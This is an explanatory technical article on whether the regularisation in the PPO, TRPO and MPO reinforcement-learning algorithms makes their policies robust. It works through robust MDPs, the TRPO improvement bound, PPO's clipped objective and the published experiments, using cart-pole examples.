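# Are PPO, TRPO and MPO robust because of their regularisation? What experiments and theory show

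## What regularisation and robustness mean in policy search

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Policy search methods work directly on the policy, the program's rule for choosing actions. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine et al., 2015) introduced TRPO, which limits how far the policy may move at each step of learning. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski et al., 2017) introduced PPO, a simpler method meant to have a similar effect. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg et al., 2018) introduced MPO, which builds similar limits into a different learning scheme.

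Restraints like these are forms of regularisation, designed to keep training stable. Later researchers asked whether they also make the finished policy robust, meaning that it still performs well when the environment differs from the one it was trained in. "Regularisation" and "robustness" each cover several different things, so a claim that links one kind of regularisation to one kind of robustness may be false for other kinds.

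### The decision problem

A standard toy problem has a cart on a short track with a pole hinged on top. At each moment the program pushes the cart left or right, and it earns a reward of 1 for every moment the pole stays up. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such a task formally. It consists of a set of states (here the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and turning speed), a set of actions, a reward function r, the transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a rule for where each attempt starts. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. Changing the pole's length changes P, because a long pole topples more slowly than a short one and responds differently to a push, but the length is not part of the state.

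A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of all rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. For example, if γ = 0.99 and the reward is 1 for each step a pole stays balanced, the return is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 if the pole never falls and about 9.6 if it falls after ten steps.

Three more quantities describe how good a state or action is. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under the policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the program takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The advantage is the difference, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Suppose the pole leans right and the policy pushes left or right with equal probability. If pushing right has an action value of 70 and pushing left has an action value of 50, the state has a value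 of 60, and the advantages are +10 for pushing right and −10 for pushing left. Learning mostly shifts probability towards actions with positive advantage.

On its own, this process tends to remove the randomness from a policy. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves that in an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state is at least as good as any other. An algorithm that rewards randomness therefore encourages something that the ordinary task does not require.

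### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how random a policy is in a given state: H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a), summed over the actions. A policy that pushes left or right with equal probability has entropy ln 2, about 0.69. One that pushes right nine times in ten has entropy 0.33, and one that always pushes right has entropy 0.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution p is from another, q: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)). It is zero only when the two are the same. If p is the 90/10 policy and q is the fair coin, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. Swapping them gives 0.51, so the order has to be stated. Changing a policy from 50/50 to 60/40 gives a KL divergence of about 0.02 from the old policy to the new one, roughly the size of the first PPO update that Schulman and colleagues plot for a simulated hopping robot.

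Apart from a constant, rewarding entropy is the same as penalising KL divergence from a policy that picks all actions equally often. In the example, the KL divergence of 0.37 is the entropy of the coin minus the entropy of the 90/10 policy.

### Kinds of regulariser

Kleuker, Plaat and Moerland (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization in Policy Mirror Descent*, draw the distinction that matters most here. In the family of algorithms they study, each update picks, in every state, the new policy π that maximises

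Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) − α h(π) − λ D(π, π_old).

The last term is the drift regulariser. D measures the distance from the previous policy, and λ sets how strongly the objective penalises it. The middle term is the MDP regulariser, where h is a fixed function of the policy, such as its negative entropy, and α sets its weight. The action values include the h terms from later steps, so this regulariser is part of the task itself.

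In the pole example, a drift penalty changes how fast the policy converges, while an entropy bonus changes the policy it converges to. Suppose the action values are still 70 and 50, and the program starts by choosing each action with probability 0.5. With only a drift penalty, using KL(π‖π_old) as the distance and λ = 10, the best update multiplies each old probability by e^(Q/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The probability of pushing right rises to 0.88 after the first update, 0.98 after the second and above 0.997 after the third, and it approaches 1 with further updates. With only an entropy bonus and α = 10, the first update also gives 0.88, but the probability stays there after every later update.

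A KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy is the same kind of regulariser as the entropy bonus, although its formula can look identical to that of a drift penalty. A drift penalty measures the change from the previous policy, which moves with each update, so the penalty shrinks to zero as learning settles. PPO can contain both kinds of regulariser. Its clipping acts as a drift regulariser by removing the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion. Schulman and colleagues also allow an entropy bonus to encourage exploration, but they left it out when they compared versions of the algorithm on simulated robots. The claim that PPO is robust because of its regularisation may therefore refer to either the clipping or the entropy bonus, which is often switched off.

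Two other kinds of penalty act on the policy itself rather than on the update or the task. Weight decay, which Kleuker and colleagues class as a technique borrowed from supervised learning, keeps the neural network's weights small. A smoothness penalty penalises the policy for acting very differently in two nearly identical states, such as with the pole at 2 degrees and at 2.1. Both are optional additions to TRPO, PPO and MPO.

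### Kinds of robustness

In the papers that introduced the three algorithms, "robust" mostly describes the training procedure. The PPO paper defines it as "successful on a variety of problems without hyperparameter tuning". (Hyperparameters are the settings, such as α or λ, that a person picks before training starts.) The TRPO paper reports "robust performance on a wide variety of tasks" and little need for tuning. Abdolmaleki and colleagues list "robustness to hyperparameter settings" among the strengths of MPO, though they remark in passing that penalising determinism can encourage robustness. Kleuker and colleagues still use the word in this sense. They score robustness by estimating how likely a randomly chosen pair of α and λ is to reach a given level of performance, and they test each policy in the environment where it trained. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*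 (2026) likewise describes PPO as a method that stabilises training by constraining the change in each update.

All of this is robustness to training settings, and it is a property of the algorithm. The finished policy can be robust or fragile in other ways:

- Observation noise: the pole behaves as before, but the sensor misreads its angle by a degree. A smoothness penalty aims directly at this case.
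- Changed rewards: the physics stays the same, but the score now also depends on keeping the cart near the middle of the track.
- Changed dynamics: the pole is longer, or the cart heavier, than in training.

None of these follows from insensitivity to settings. With almost any settings, an algorithm could find a policy that balances a half-metre pole very well, but all of those policies might fail to balance a one-metre pole.

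What counts as a change depends on the nominal environment, the one used for training. Schulman and colleagues used PPO to train a simulated humanoid on a task in which cubes pelt it and it has to get up off the ground. Because the cubes were part of the training environment, the policy's success is little evidence of robustness to disturbances that were absent from training.

### The robust MDP

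To turn robustness to changed rewards or dynamics into mathematics, theorists imagine an adversary. They fix an uncertainty set U of possible dynamics and rewards, usually centred on the nominal ones, and look for the policy with the best worst case:

max over π of [ min over (P, r) in U of R(π; P, r) ],

where R is the expected return. This is a robust MDP. If U contains only the nominal environment, the ordinary problem comes back, and a larger U demands more protection. The set may come from data. When it contains the true dynamics with probability 95 per cent, as Grand-Clément notes, the resulting policy earns at least its computed worst-case return with at least that probability.

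The worst case can favour a different policy from the average. Take two policies and three pole lengths, with invented returns:

| Policy | Half length | Nominal length | Double length | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 98 | 40 | 78 | 40 |
| B | 76 | 78 | 71 | 75 | 71 |

Policy A has the higher return in the nominal environment and on average, but policy B is optimal in the robust MDP. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) distinguish robust reinforcement learning, which maximises worst-case reward, from three related areas. Domain randomisation trains across many varied environments and maximises the average reward. Research on generalisation also looks at average performance, but in new environments. Classical robust control seeks stability regardless of any reward. An experiment that reports mean return over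 a range of pole lengths therefore does not measure what a max-min theorem guarantees, which concerns the worst case.

Changed rewards are easier to analyse than changed dynamics. The return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of each pair's discounted visit frequency times its reward. A new reward function doesn't change how often a fixed policy visits each pair, so the return is linear in the reward. New dynamics do change these frequencies, and an early deviation affects the rest of the trajectory.

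With uncertain dynamics, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance in reasonable time. Grand-Clément gives a proof adapted from Joel Goh and colleagues. In the proof, states are junctions on a map, the permitted transitions follow its roads, and a constraint links the transitions out of different states. Only one state gives a reward, so the adversary minimises reward by keeping the process away from that state for as long as possible. The longest absence would be a tour that visits every other junction exactly once before returning, and deciding whether a map has such a tour is NP-hard.

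### Rectangularity

The usual way out is an assumption called rectangularity. An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if the adversary can choose the transitions out of each state independently of its choices elsewhere, much as a rectangle lets x and y vary separately. The worst-case value of a policy then obeys an equation that handles one state at a time:

V(s) = min over P_s in U_s of Σ π(a|s) Σ P_s(s′|a) [ r(s,a) + γ V(s′) ],

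where the sums run over actions and next states, U_s lists the transitions allowed out of s, and the rewards are taken as known. Start from any guess for V, apply the right-hand side again and again, and the largest error shrinks at least by the factor γ each time. In effect the adversary faces an MDP of its own, in which its actions are choices of transition probabilities and its reward is the program's loss. If the set is also convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and compact (closed and bounded), a similar equation yields the best robust policy, and that policy needs no memory of the past.

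Grand-Clément offers a quick test of whether the standard theory applies: no unknown parameter may appear in the transitions out of two different states. Pole length fails because the same length affects the transitions out of every state. To apply the theory anyway, one has to enlarge the uncertainty set until the adversary can use a long pole whenever the pole leans left and a short one whenever it leans right. A guarantee over the larger set still covers every real pole, but it may be very pessimistic because it also covers poles that cannot exist.

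Rectangularity also affects whether randomness makes a policy more robust. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, two actions each lead to either a good state or a bad one. The first reaches the good state with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, and an adversary picks p. A policy that always takes the same action can end up in the bad state every time, while one that tosses a fair coin reaches the good state half the time whatever p is. Under a stronger condition called sa-rectangularity, the adversary sets the odds for each action separately, so it can send both actions to the bad state and tossing a coin doesn't help. Some deterministic policy is always among the best under that condition. Randomness is useful as a hedge only when harming one action limits how much the adversary can harm another.

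### The question

Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, observed that many studies had explained how regularised policy search works and how fast it converges, but few had examined why it can produce policies that withstand external perturbations. They link regularising the policy to robustness against uncertain rewards, and show that robustness against uncertain dynamics needs a further term.

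The question has a theoretical and an experimental form. Both concern a policy trained in the nominal environment with a particular regulariser. The theoretical question is whether this training guarantees a worst-case return over some uncertainty set, and whether that set includes changes people expect, such as a pole twice as long. The experimental question is whether the policy loses less return under such a change than a policy trained in the same way without the regulariser. This comparison is essential because the network, the amount of training or an easy task could also explain why a policy still works with a longer pole.

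Both forms make immediate sense for an MDP regulariser, because it helps determine which policy is best. They are harder to believe for a drift regulariser, because its penalty vanishes by the time the policy stops changing. It can therefore make the final policy more robust only by changing the course of training. It could steer training towards one good policy rather than another, or leave the policy short of convergence when training ends.

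## Limiting each change of policy: from conservative policy iteration to TRPO, 2001–2015

A policy search program learns from data generated by its own policy: it runs the current policy, estimates advantages from the results, updates the policy and repeats. Suppose a cart-pole policy keeps the pole within two degrees of upright. Its data contain almost no examples of a pole at ten degrees. After a large update, the new policy may often let the pole reach ten degrees, where the advantage estimates are little better than guesses. The pole falls sooner, and the next batch consists mostly of short failures, which contain little information about balancing. *PPO in the Fisher-Rao Geometry* (Lascu, Šiška and Szpruch, 2025) gives this dependence of the data on the current policy as the reason a badly chosen step size can make performance worse.

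An identity that Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved and used makes the difficulty precise. If R(π) is the expected return of the old policy π, the return of a new policy π′ is

R(π′) = R(π) + Σ ρ_π′(s) Σ π′(a|s) A_π(s,a),

where the sums run over states and actions, and ρ_π′(s) is the discounted number of visits that the new policy makes to state s. The program can estimate the old policy's advantages A_π from its data. It cannot count the new policy's visits, because the new policy has not run yet. The usual remedy is to put the old policy's visits in their place, which gives a surrogate for the return:

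L(π′) = R(π) + Σ ρ_π(s) Σ π′(a|s) A_π(s,a).

For very small changes of policy, L and R rise and fall together. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains that, for larger changes, the old policy's action values predict the new policy's performance well if the two policies visit similar states, which they do if the policies are similar. The methods below all keep successive policies similar, but they differ in how they measure similarity and in their theoretical guarantees.

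### The natural policy gradient

Gradient ascent, the simplest form of policy search, changes the policy's parameters (for instance, the weights of a neural network) in the direction that increases return fastest. That direction depends on how distance between two settings of the parameters is measured. The usual measure adds up the squared changes in the parameters, so it depends on arbitrary units, and changes of the same size can alter the policy's behaviour greatly or hardly at all.

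In *A Natural Policy Gradient*, Kakade (2001) measured the size of a parameter change by its effect on the action probabilities, using the Fisher information matrix F. For a small parameter change Δθ, the average KL divergence between the old and new policies is approximately ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ. The direction of steepest ascent under this measure is the natural gradient, F⁻¹g, where g is the ordinary gradient.

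An example with two states, i and j, shows why the measure matters. In each state the program can stay or cross to the other. Staying in i earns an average reward of 1 and staying in j earns 2, but at the start the program spends 80 per cent of its time in i. The ordinary gradient weights the learning in each state by how often the program visits it, so the program learns to stay in i sooner than it learns to stay in j, which makes visits to j rarer and slows learning there even more. In Kakade's calculation the share of time spent in j fell as low as one part in ten million before the policy recovered. The natural gradient evens out the learning between the states, and it reached the best policy about ten million times sooner. Both results came from exact gradients, whereas a program learning from samples would hardly ever have visited state j.

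Kakade also tested the natural gradient on Tetris. Greedy policy iteration, which estimates the action values and then always takes the action that looks best, improved quickly and then got much worse. Kakade reproduced this decline but could not explain it. The natural gradient learned somewhat more slowly but did not decline, and it did far better than the ordinary gradient.

The natural gradient gives a direction for the step but not a safe length. For a common class of policies, Kakade proved that an infinitely long step in this direction produces the greedy policy, the kind that failed in Tetris. Testing several lengths and keeping one that improves the return would avoid this, but would require extra tests.

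### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford found a formula for the length. They began with the danger of greedy updates. If the estimated value of some state is wrong by as much as e, the return of the greedy policy can fall by up to 2γe/(1−γ), which is 198 times e when γ = 0.99. Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, therefore moves only part of the way from the old policy π to a greedy candidate π′:

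π_new(a|s) = (1 − m) π(a|s) + m π′(a|s).

At each step the program follows the candidate with probability m and the old policy otherwise. Kakade and Langford proved that the return then changes by at least

m/(1−γ) × [ A − 2mγε / (1 − γ(1−m)) ].

Here A is the candidate's average advantage over the states that the old policy visits, and ε is the largest size of its average advantage in any single state. The gain grows in proportion to m, while for small m the penalty grows with m². This is because the surrogate accounts correctly for a single departure from the old policy. Errors arise only when the program departs at least twice, once to reach unfamiliar states and again after it has arrived. A small enough m therefore guarantees improvement whenever A is positive, even if the candidate chooses badly in some states.

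The safe values of m are very small. Kakade and Langford multiply all returns and advantages by 1 − γ, so that returns lie between 0 and the largest reward. If that reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and A is 0.1, their formula gives m = 0.00025. The new policy then uses the candidate's action in an average of one decision in 4,000, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Their main theorem also allows for sampling error. With a probability the user sets in advance, every update improves the policy, and the algorithm stops after a number of updates that does not depend on the number of states. The theorem assumes that the program can restart from a chosen spread of states, such as poles at many different angles, and the guaranteed improvement is in the return from those starts. The final policy is close to optimal only if the starts cover the states that an optimal policy visits.

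Mixtures are awkward to use with neural networks because each update adds another policy to the mixture. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) reports that no version of conservative policy iteration yet kept its guarantee at every step when a function such as a neural network replaced exact tables of values.

### Relative entropy policy search

Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, limited policy changes for a different reason, to avoid losing information. A policy that switches entirely to the best action seen so far stops trying the others. Choosing purely by observed return also leads it to avoid states where the program happens to have tried only bad actions.

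Their method, REPS, maximises return subject to a limit on a KL divergence. The divergence runs from the new policy's frequencies of state-action pairs to the frequencies in the observed data. It therefore restricts where the program goes as well as what it does there. When the data come from the previous policy, the solution has the form

π_new(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) e^(B(s,a)/λ),

where B(s,a) is the expected reward plus the value of the next state, minus the value of the present one, and so plays the part of an advantage. This is the multiplicative update that a drift penalty produced in the pole example. The difference is that the user sets the permitted divergence and the algorithm works out λ. If the actions differ greatly in B, the same limit requires a larger λ.

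Peters and colleagues gave no proof that each update improves the policy. They advised choosing the limit to suit the problem and the number of samples, and warned that far too large a value can destroy the policy. REPS did better than both the ordinary and the natural gradient on three small test problems, with results averaged over 150 runs. In a simulation of robot table tennis, where the program had to choose among ready-made strokes, the result depended heavily on the starting policy. Even with the limit on each update, training that started from a success rate of about 24 per cent could settle early at about 39 per cent, while better starting policies led to rates as high as 59 per cent.

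### The TRPO bound

Schulman and colleagues extended Kakade and Langford's guarantee from mixtures to any pair of policies that choose actions at random. The proof uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For example, the distance between a 50/50 policy and a 60/40 policy is 0.1. In the argument below, d is the largest such distance between the old and new policies in any state, and ε is now the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state.

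1. Run the two policies in two copies of the environment, using the same random numbers. It is possible to arrange the draws so that, in the same state, the policies choose different actions with probability at most d.
2. The old policy's advantages average to zero over its own actions. The new policy's average advantage in a state therefore comes only from disagreements, and its size is at most 2dε.
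3. Until the first disagreement both copies pass through the same states. The chance of a disagreement before step t is at most 1 − (1−d)ᵗ, and after one the average advantages in the two copies can differ by up to 4dε.
4. Discounting these differences and adding them over all steps shows that L(π′) misses the true return R(π′) by at most 4εγd²/(1−γ)².
5. The square of the total variation distance is never larger than the KL divergence, so the largest KL divergence in any state can replace d².

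The result is

R(π′) ≥ L(π′) − C × max over s of KL(π(·|s) ‖ π′(·|s)), with C = 4εγ/(1−γ)².

When π′ = π, the right-hand side equals R(π), so the π′ that maximises it has a return of at least R(π). Repeating this maximisation with exact advantages therefore never makes the policy worse.

The constant C can make updates very small. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, it is 4 × 0.99 / 0.01² = 39,600. In an artificial task, one action earns 1 and the other loses 1 in every state. Under a 50/50 starting policy, their advantages are 1 and −1. Raising the probability of the better action from 0.5 to 0.5 + x increases the surrogate by 200x and adds a penalty of about 79,200x². The best x is about 0.0013, so the first update raises the probability only to 0.5013. This guarantees a gain of about 0.13, whereas always choosing the better action would gain 100. Actions in this task don't affect which states come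 next, so the surrogate is exact and no penalty is needed. The bound still applies the same penalty because C depends only on γ and ε.

An ε of 1 is also small. In the earlier example, the leaning pole had advantages of plus and minus 10, which would make C at least 396,000. Lascu and colleagues restate the bound using the largest reward instead of the largest advantage. For rewards of at most 1, the constant is then 4γ/(1−γ)³, or 3.96 million.

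### From the bound to a working algorithm

Schulman and colleagues accepted that the theoretical penalty would make learning far too slow. TRPO therefore replaces the penalty and several other parts of the procedure, and each replacement removes something the proof depends on.

The first replacement is a fixed limit δ on the KL divergence, within which TRPO maximises the surrogate. A smaller penalty would also have allowed larger steps, but Schulman and colleagues found it hard to choose one that worked reliably. They set δ to 0.01 in all their experiments. In the two-action task, this lets the probability move from 0.5 to 0.57 in one update, with a KL divergence about 3,000 times as large as under the original penalty. The surrogate rises by about 14, but the original penalty for this step would be C times 0.01, or 396, so the proof no longer rules out a fall in return.

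TRPO also limits the average KL divergence over the states that the old policy visits, rather than the maximum over all states as in the theorem, because enforcing a separate limit in every state is impractical. With an average, the policy can change drastically in a rarely visited state. If a state accounts for one visit in a thousand, the KL divergence there could reach 10, provided the policy changes nowhere else. That is enough to turn an even choice between two actions into one where the chance of picking one of them is less than one in a billion. This matters for robustness because a change in the environment can make a rare state common. For training, the average seemed to work about as well. On the cart-pole task, the only one where Schulman and colleagues could compute the maximum, the version that limited the maximum learned somewhat more slowly than TRPO.

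Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, worked out how much of the guarantee survives these two replacements. They proved a bound that uses the average divergence, and from it that one exact update with limit δ can lower the return by at most

√(2δ) γε / (1−γ)²,

where ε is the largest size of the new policy's average advantage in any state. So the guarantee of no decline becomes a limit on the decline, and a loose one. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and an ε of only 0.1, the permitted fall is 140, more than the return of 100 for a pole that never falls. Lascu and colleagues have since proved a tighter bound, which averages the squared total variation distance. It needs an extra assumption that limits how much weight the analysis can give to states that the old policy rarely visits.

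Sample estimates replace exact advantages. The TRPO proof does not account for estimation error, although Schulman and colleagues note that Kakade and Langford's arguments could cover it. With finite data, an update can raise the estimated surrogate while lowering the true surrogate.

Finally, TRPO approximates the search for the best policy within the limit. It replaces the surrogate with a linear function and the KL divergence with a quadratic function based on the Fisher matrix F. The solution points along F⁻¹g, the natural gradient. For a network with thousands of parameters, F is too large to store or invert efficiently, so TRPO uses the conjugate gradient method, which approximates the solution by repeatedly multiplying F by a vector. In practice, ten iterations were enough, and the multiplications needed only a tenth of the data. TRPO then computes the longest step that keeps the quadratic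 approximation within δ and, if necessary, shortens it until the surrogate improves and the measured average KL divergence is also within δ.

Because this procedure searches along only one direction, it does not find the exact maximum on which the theorem relies. The final shortening, called a line search, catches steps for which the approximations fail. Schulman and colleagues found that without it, the algorithm occasionally took a step so large that performance collapsed. The line search still uses the surrogate and the old data, so it does not confirm that the true return has risen. *Natural, Trust Region and Proximal Policy Optimization*, an online overview from appliedAI, compares TRPO with trust-region methods in general optimisation. Those methods check the improvement they predicted against the one they obtained, which TRPO does not do, and may enlarge the region as well as shrink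 it.

Despite these losses, TRPO trained well on simulated robots. Schulman and colleagues compared it with a natural gradient method that used a fixed penalty coefficient, and they chose the best of several step sizes for that method. Over five runs of each method, the natural gradient did well on the cart-pole and a swimming robot but never learned to hop or walk forwards. TRPO learned all four tasks with the same δ. Both methods update the policy in the same direction, so this is good evidence that fixing the KL divergence of each step helps training. All the tests used the training environments.

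Researchers also still use the bound as a starting point for new algorithms, including ones that train language models. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on it, and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) again replaces the maximum KL divergence with an average to make the problem tractable.

### The same environment before and after

The TRPO bound assumes a single set of transition probabilities P. The old and new policies both act under P, and the advantages are calculated from values under P. The third step of the proof depends on this, because it requires two copies of the environment to pass through the same states for as long as the policies choose the same actions. If one copy had a longer pole, the copies could reach different states immediately, even if the policies chose the same actions.

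The argument behind the first identity in this section also works for one policy in two environments. If P̃ stands for the changed dynamics, then

R(π; P̃) − R(π; P) = γ Σ ρ̃(s) Σ π(a|s) Σ [ P̃(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a) ] V(s′),

where ρ̃ counts discounted visits in the changed environment, V is the policy's value function in the nominal one, and rewards for each state and action stay the same. No distance between policies appears, because there is only one policy. Suppose it balances the pole forever in training and earns 100. In the changed environment, a gust knocks the pole over with probability 0.01 after each step. The return falls to 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50. The KL divergence between the policy and itself is zero, so no choice of δ, however small, limits this loss.

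A small δ also does not keep the final policy close to the first one. In the two-action task, about ten updates at δ = 0.01 can take the policy from choosing each action half the time to choosing one of them 99% of the time. Schulman and colleagues ran 200 updates on their robot tasks.

"Trust Region Policy Optimization" mentions that Levine and Abbeel (2014) used a KL limit to keep the policy in regions where a learned model of the environment's dynamics was still accurate. That limit protects against errors in the model of an unchanged environment, and TRPO learns no such model.

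Steady improvement in training can even reduce performance elsewhere. In the earlier table of invented returns, an algorithm could move from policy B to policy A in tiny steps, each of which raises the nominal return and satisfies the TRPO bound. Its return on the double-length pole would still fall by 31 points. In another task, similar steps might raise both returns. The bound cannot distinguish the two cases because it does not depend on the dynamics of the longer pole.

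## PPO and MPO, 2017–2018

TRPO makes one policy update from each batch of data, using the conjugate gradient method and a line search. With PPO, Schulman and colleagues aimed for the same reliability from ordinary gradient steps. They also wanted a method that, unlike TRPO, suits networks shared by the policy and value function and networks with random noise such as dropout, which switches off random units during training. PPO builds the restraint on policy changes into the objective, so standard software can optimise it directly.

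PPO also reuses its data. In the robot experiments, it splits each batch of 2,048 timesteps into 32 minibatches and goes through them all ten times, taking 320 gradient steps. This is risky without a limit on policy changes, because the surrogate is accurate only near the policy that collected the data but keeps increasing as the policy moves away. Schulman and colleagues found that repeated gradient steps on the same data often led to destructively large policy changes.

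### The clipped objective

For each action in the batch, let w be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. TRPO's surrogate averages w × A, where A is the estimated advantage. PPO instead averages

min( w × A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ).

The clip function leaves w alone inside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer end of the range. Here ε is a setting, usually 0.2, so the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Outside it there are four cases:

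| Advantage A | Ratio w | w × A | Clipped w × A | Objective | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none (flat) |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | raises w |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | lowers w |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none (flat) |

With an advantage of +1 and a ratio of 1.5, the policy has already made a good action much more likely. The objective is flat at 1.2, so raising the probability further doesn't increase it. With an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 0.5, the policy has already made a bad action much less likely, and the objective is flat at −0.8. If the policy has instead made a good action less likely or a bad action more likely, the minimum is the unclipped value. A bad action with a ratio of 1.5 therefore still counts as −1.5, and the gradient still pushes its probability down.

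Clipping therefore removes the incentive to leave the range, but it does not enforce a bound. At the first gradient step every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect, and a large step can move a ratio to 1.5. If the advantage is positive, that sample's gradient is then zero, so it does not bring the ratio back. Other samples can also push a ratio out of the range, because all states share the same network. Suppose the ratio for pushing right has reached 1.2 when the pole leans by 2 degrees, but is still 1.1 when it leans by 2.1 degrees. The second sample still changes the weights, which also set the action probabilities at 2 degrees, so the ratio there can rise above 1.2.

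Actually bounding the ratios would strongly restrain the policy. The average ratio, weighted by the old policy's probabilities, is always 1, so if every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the most extreme change would be from 50/50 to 60/40. The total variation distance in any state would be at most 0.1, and the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one at most about 0.02. Lascu and colleagues use the link with total variation to explain why clipping ratios is sensible, but they cite studies in which PPO often failed to keep the ratios within the intended range. How far policies move during training is a question for later experiments.

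A bound on ratios would also affect rare actions differently from a bound on KL divergence. If an action has probability 0.01, a ratio limit of 1.2 would let its probability rise to 0.012 in one update, while a KL limit of 0.02 would let it rise to about 0.044. Under an exact ratio limit, the probability would take at least 22 updates to reach 0.5, however good the action was.

Schulman and colleagues describe the clipped objective as a pessimistic bound. It is never larger than the unclipped surrogate, but it can exceed the true gain in return because the surrogate can overstate that gain. Lascu and colleagues point out that maximising the clipped objective therefore does not guarantee an improvement, even with exact advantages.

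### The KL penalty and the entropy bonus

PPO has a second form, whose objective subtracts β times the average KL divergence from the old policy to the new one. The best value of β may change during training, so the algorithm adjusts it. The user picks a target divergence, such as 0.01, and the program measures the actual divergence after each update. If it is more than 1.5 times the target, β doubles for the next update, and if it is less than the target divided by 1.5, β halves. The rule responds to an oversized update only afterwards, by increasing the penalty on the next one. Schulman and colleagues occasionally saw updates whose divergence was far from the target, but β soon adjusted.

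Either form can include the entropy bonus, which adds c × H(π) to the objective in each visited state. Schulman and colleagues set c to 0.01 for Atari games.

PPO's entropy bonus differs from the entropy term in MaxEnt RL. PPO adds the bonus to the surrogate and calculates advantages from the task's rewards alone, so the bonus encourages randomness in the current state but gives an action no credit for leading to states where the policy can be random later. MaxEnt RL does give that credit, because it includes entropy in the reward at every future step. A theorem about MaxEnt RL therefore does not automatically apply to PPO with an entropy bonus.

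The weight of 0.01 is also small. Suppose a state offers two actions whose values differ by 0.05. If training converges with exact advantages, the policy chooses the better action 99.3 per cent of the time. If the values differ by 0.01, it does so 73 per cent of the time. With rewards of ordinary size, such a bonus preserves randomness mainly between actions that are almost equally good.

### What the PPO experiments measured

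Schulman and colleagues compared the restraints on seven simulated robot tasks, training with each restraint three times per task for a million steps each time. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, then averaged each restraint's scores over its 21 runs.

| Restraint | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.39 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.3 | 0.76 / 0.82 / 0.70 |
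| Adaptive KL penalty, target 0.003 / 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.68 / 0.74 / 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty, β = 0.3 / 1 / 3 / 10 | 0.62 / 0.71 / 0.72 / 0.69 |

This is strong evidence that some restraint helps when PPO makes many gradient steps per batch. The negative score comes from one task, the half-cheetah running robot, on which training without a restraint ended far below the random policy. The evidence that clipping is better than a KL penalty is weaker. Clipping with ε = 0.2 beat the best penalty by 0.08, but clipping with ε = 0.3 scored below several of the penalties. The comparison gives no measure of the variation in scores between runs.

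With ε = 0.2, PPO then outperformed TRPO and four other methods on almost all the robot tasks. On 49 Atari games, the strongest competing method was ACER, which reuses stored experience. Averaged over all of training, PPO had the highest reward on 30 games and ACER on 18. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER had the highest on 28 games and PPO on 19. So PPO tended to learn faster on Atari but did not usually finish with the best policy. All of these scores come from the training environments.

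According to *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026), clipping is still the default in modern software and is the basis of GRPO, a method for training language models to reason. Colletti and Holzinger repeated the comparison with five runs per task. On Ant, a four-legged robot, clipping reached an average return of 2,193, against 16 for the fixed penalty and 159 for the adaptive one. On a humanoid, it reached 660, against 342 and 553. On easier tasks the methods performed about equally well. Colletti and Holzinger had tuned the settings on three of the easier tasks, so the penalties might do better on Ant with a different β. But the clipping width carried over to the harder tasks and the penalty settings did not, which supports the claim that PPO needs little tuning.

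Colletti and Holzinger also proved that a KL-style penalty reproduces the gradient of clipping exactly if each sample has its own coefficient. The coefficient is zero except in the two cases where the clipped objective is flat, where it cancels that sample's gradient. Unlike an ordinary KL penalty, this penalty does not pull the policy back after it has strayed.

### Control as inference

MPO starts from a different idea, called control as inference, which treats choosing actions as inferring which ones the program probably took, given that it succeeded at its task.

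In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) adds a yes-or-no variable to each step that records whether the step was "optimal". The probability of "yes" is e^r, where r is the step's reward, which must be zero or below for this to be a valid probability. If each action has only one possible outcome in a given state, the probability of a trajectory, given that every step was optimal, is proportional to e raised to its total reward. A trajectory with a total of −1 is about 7.4 times as probable as one with a total of −3. The resulting policy chooses better actions more often but still tries the others.

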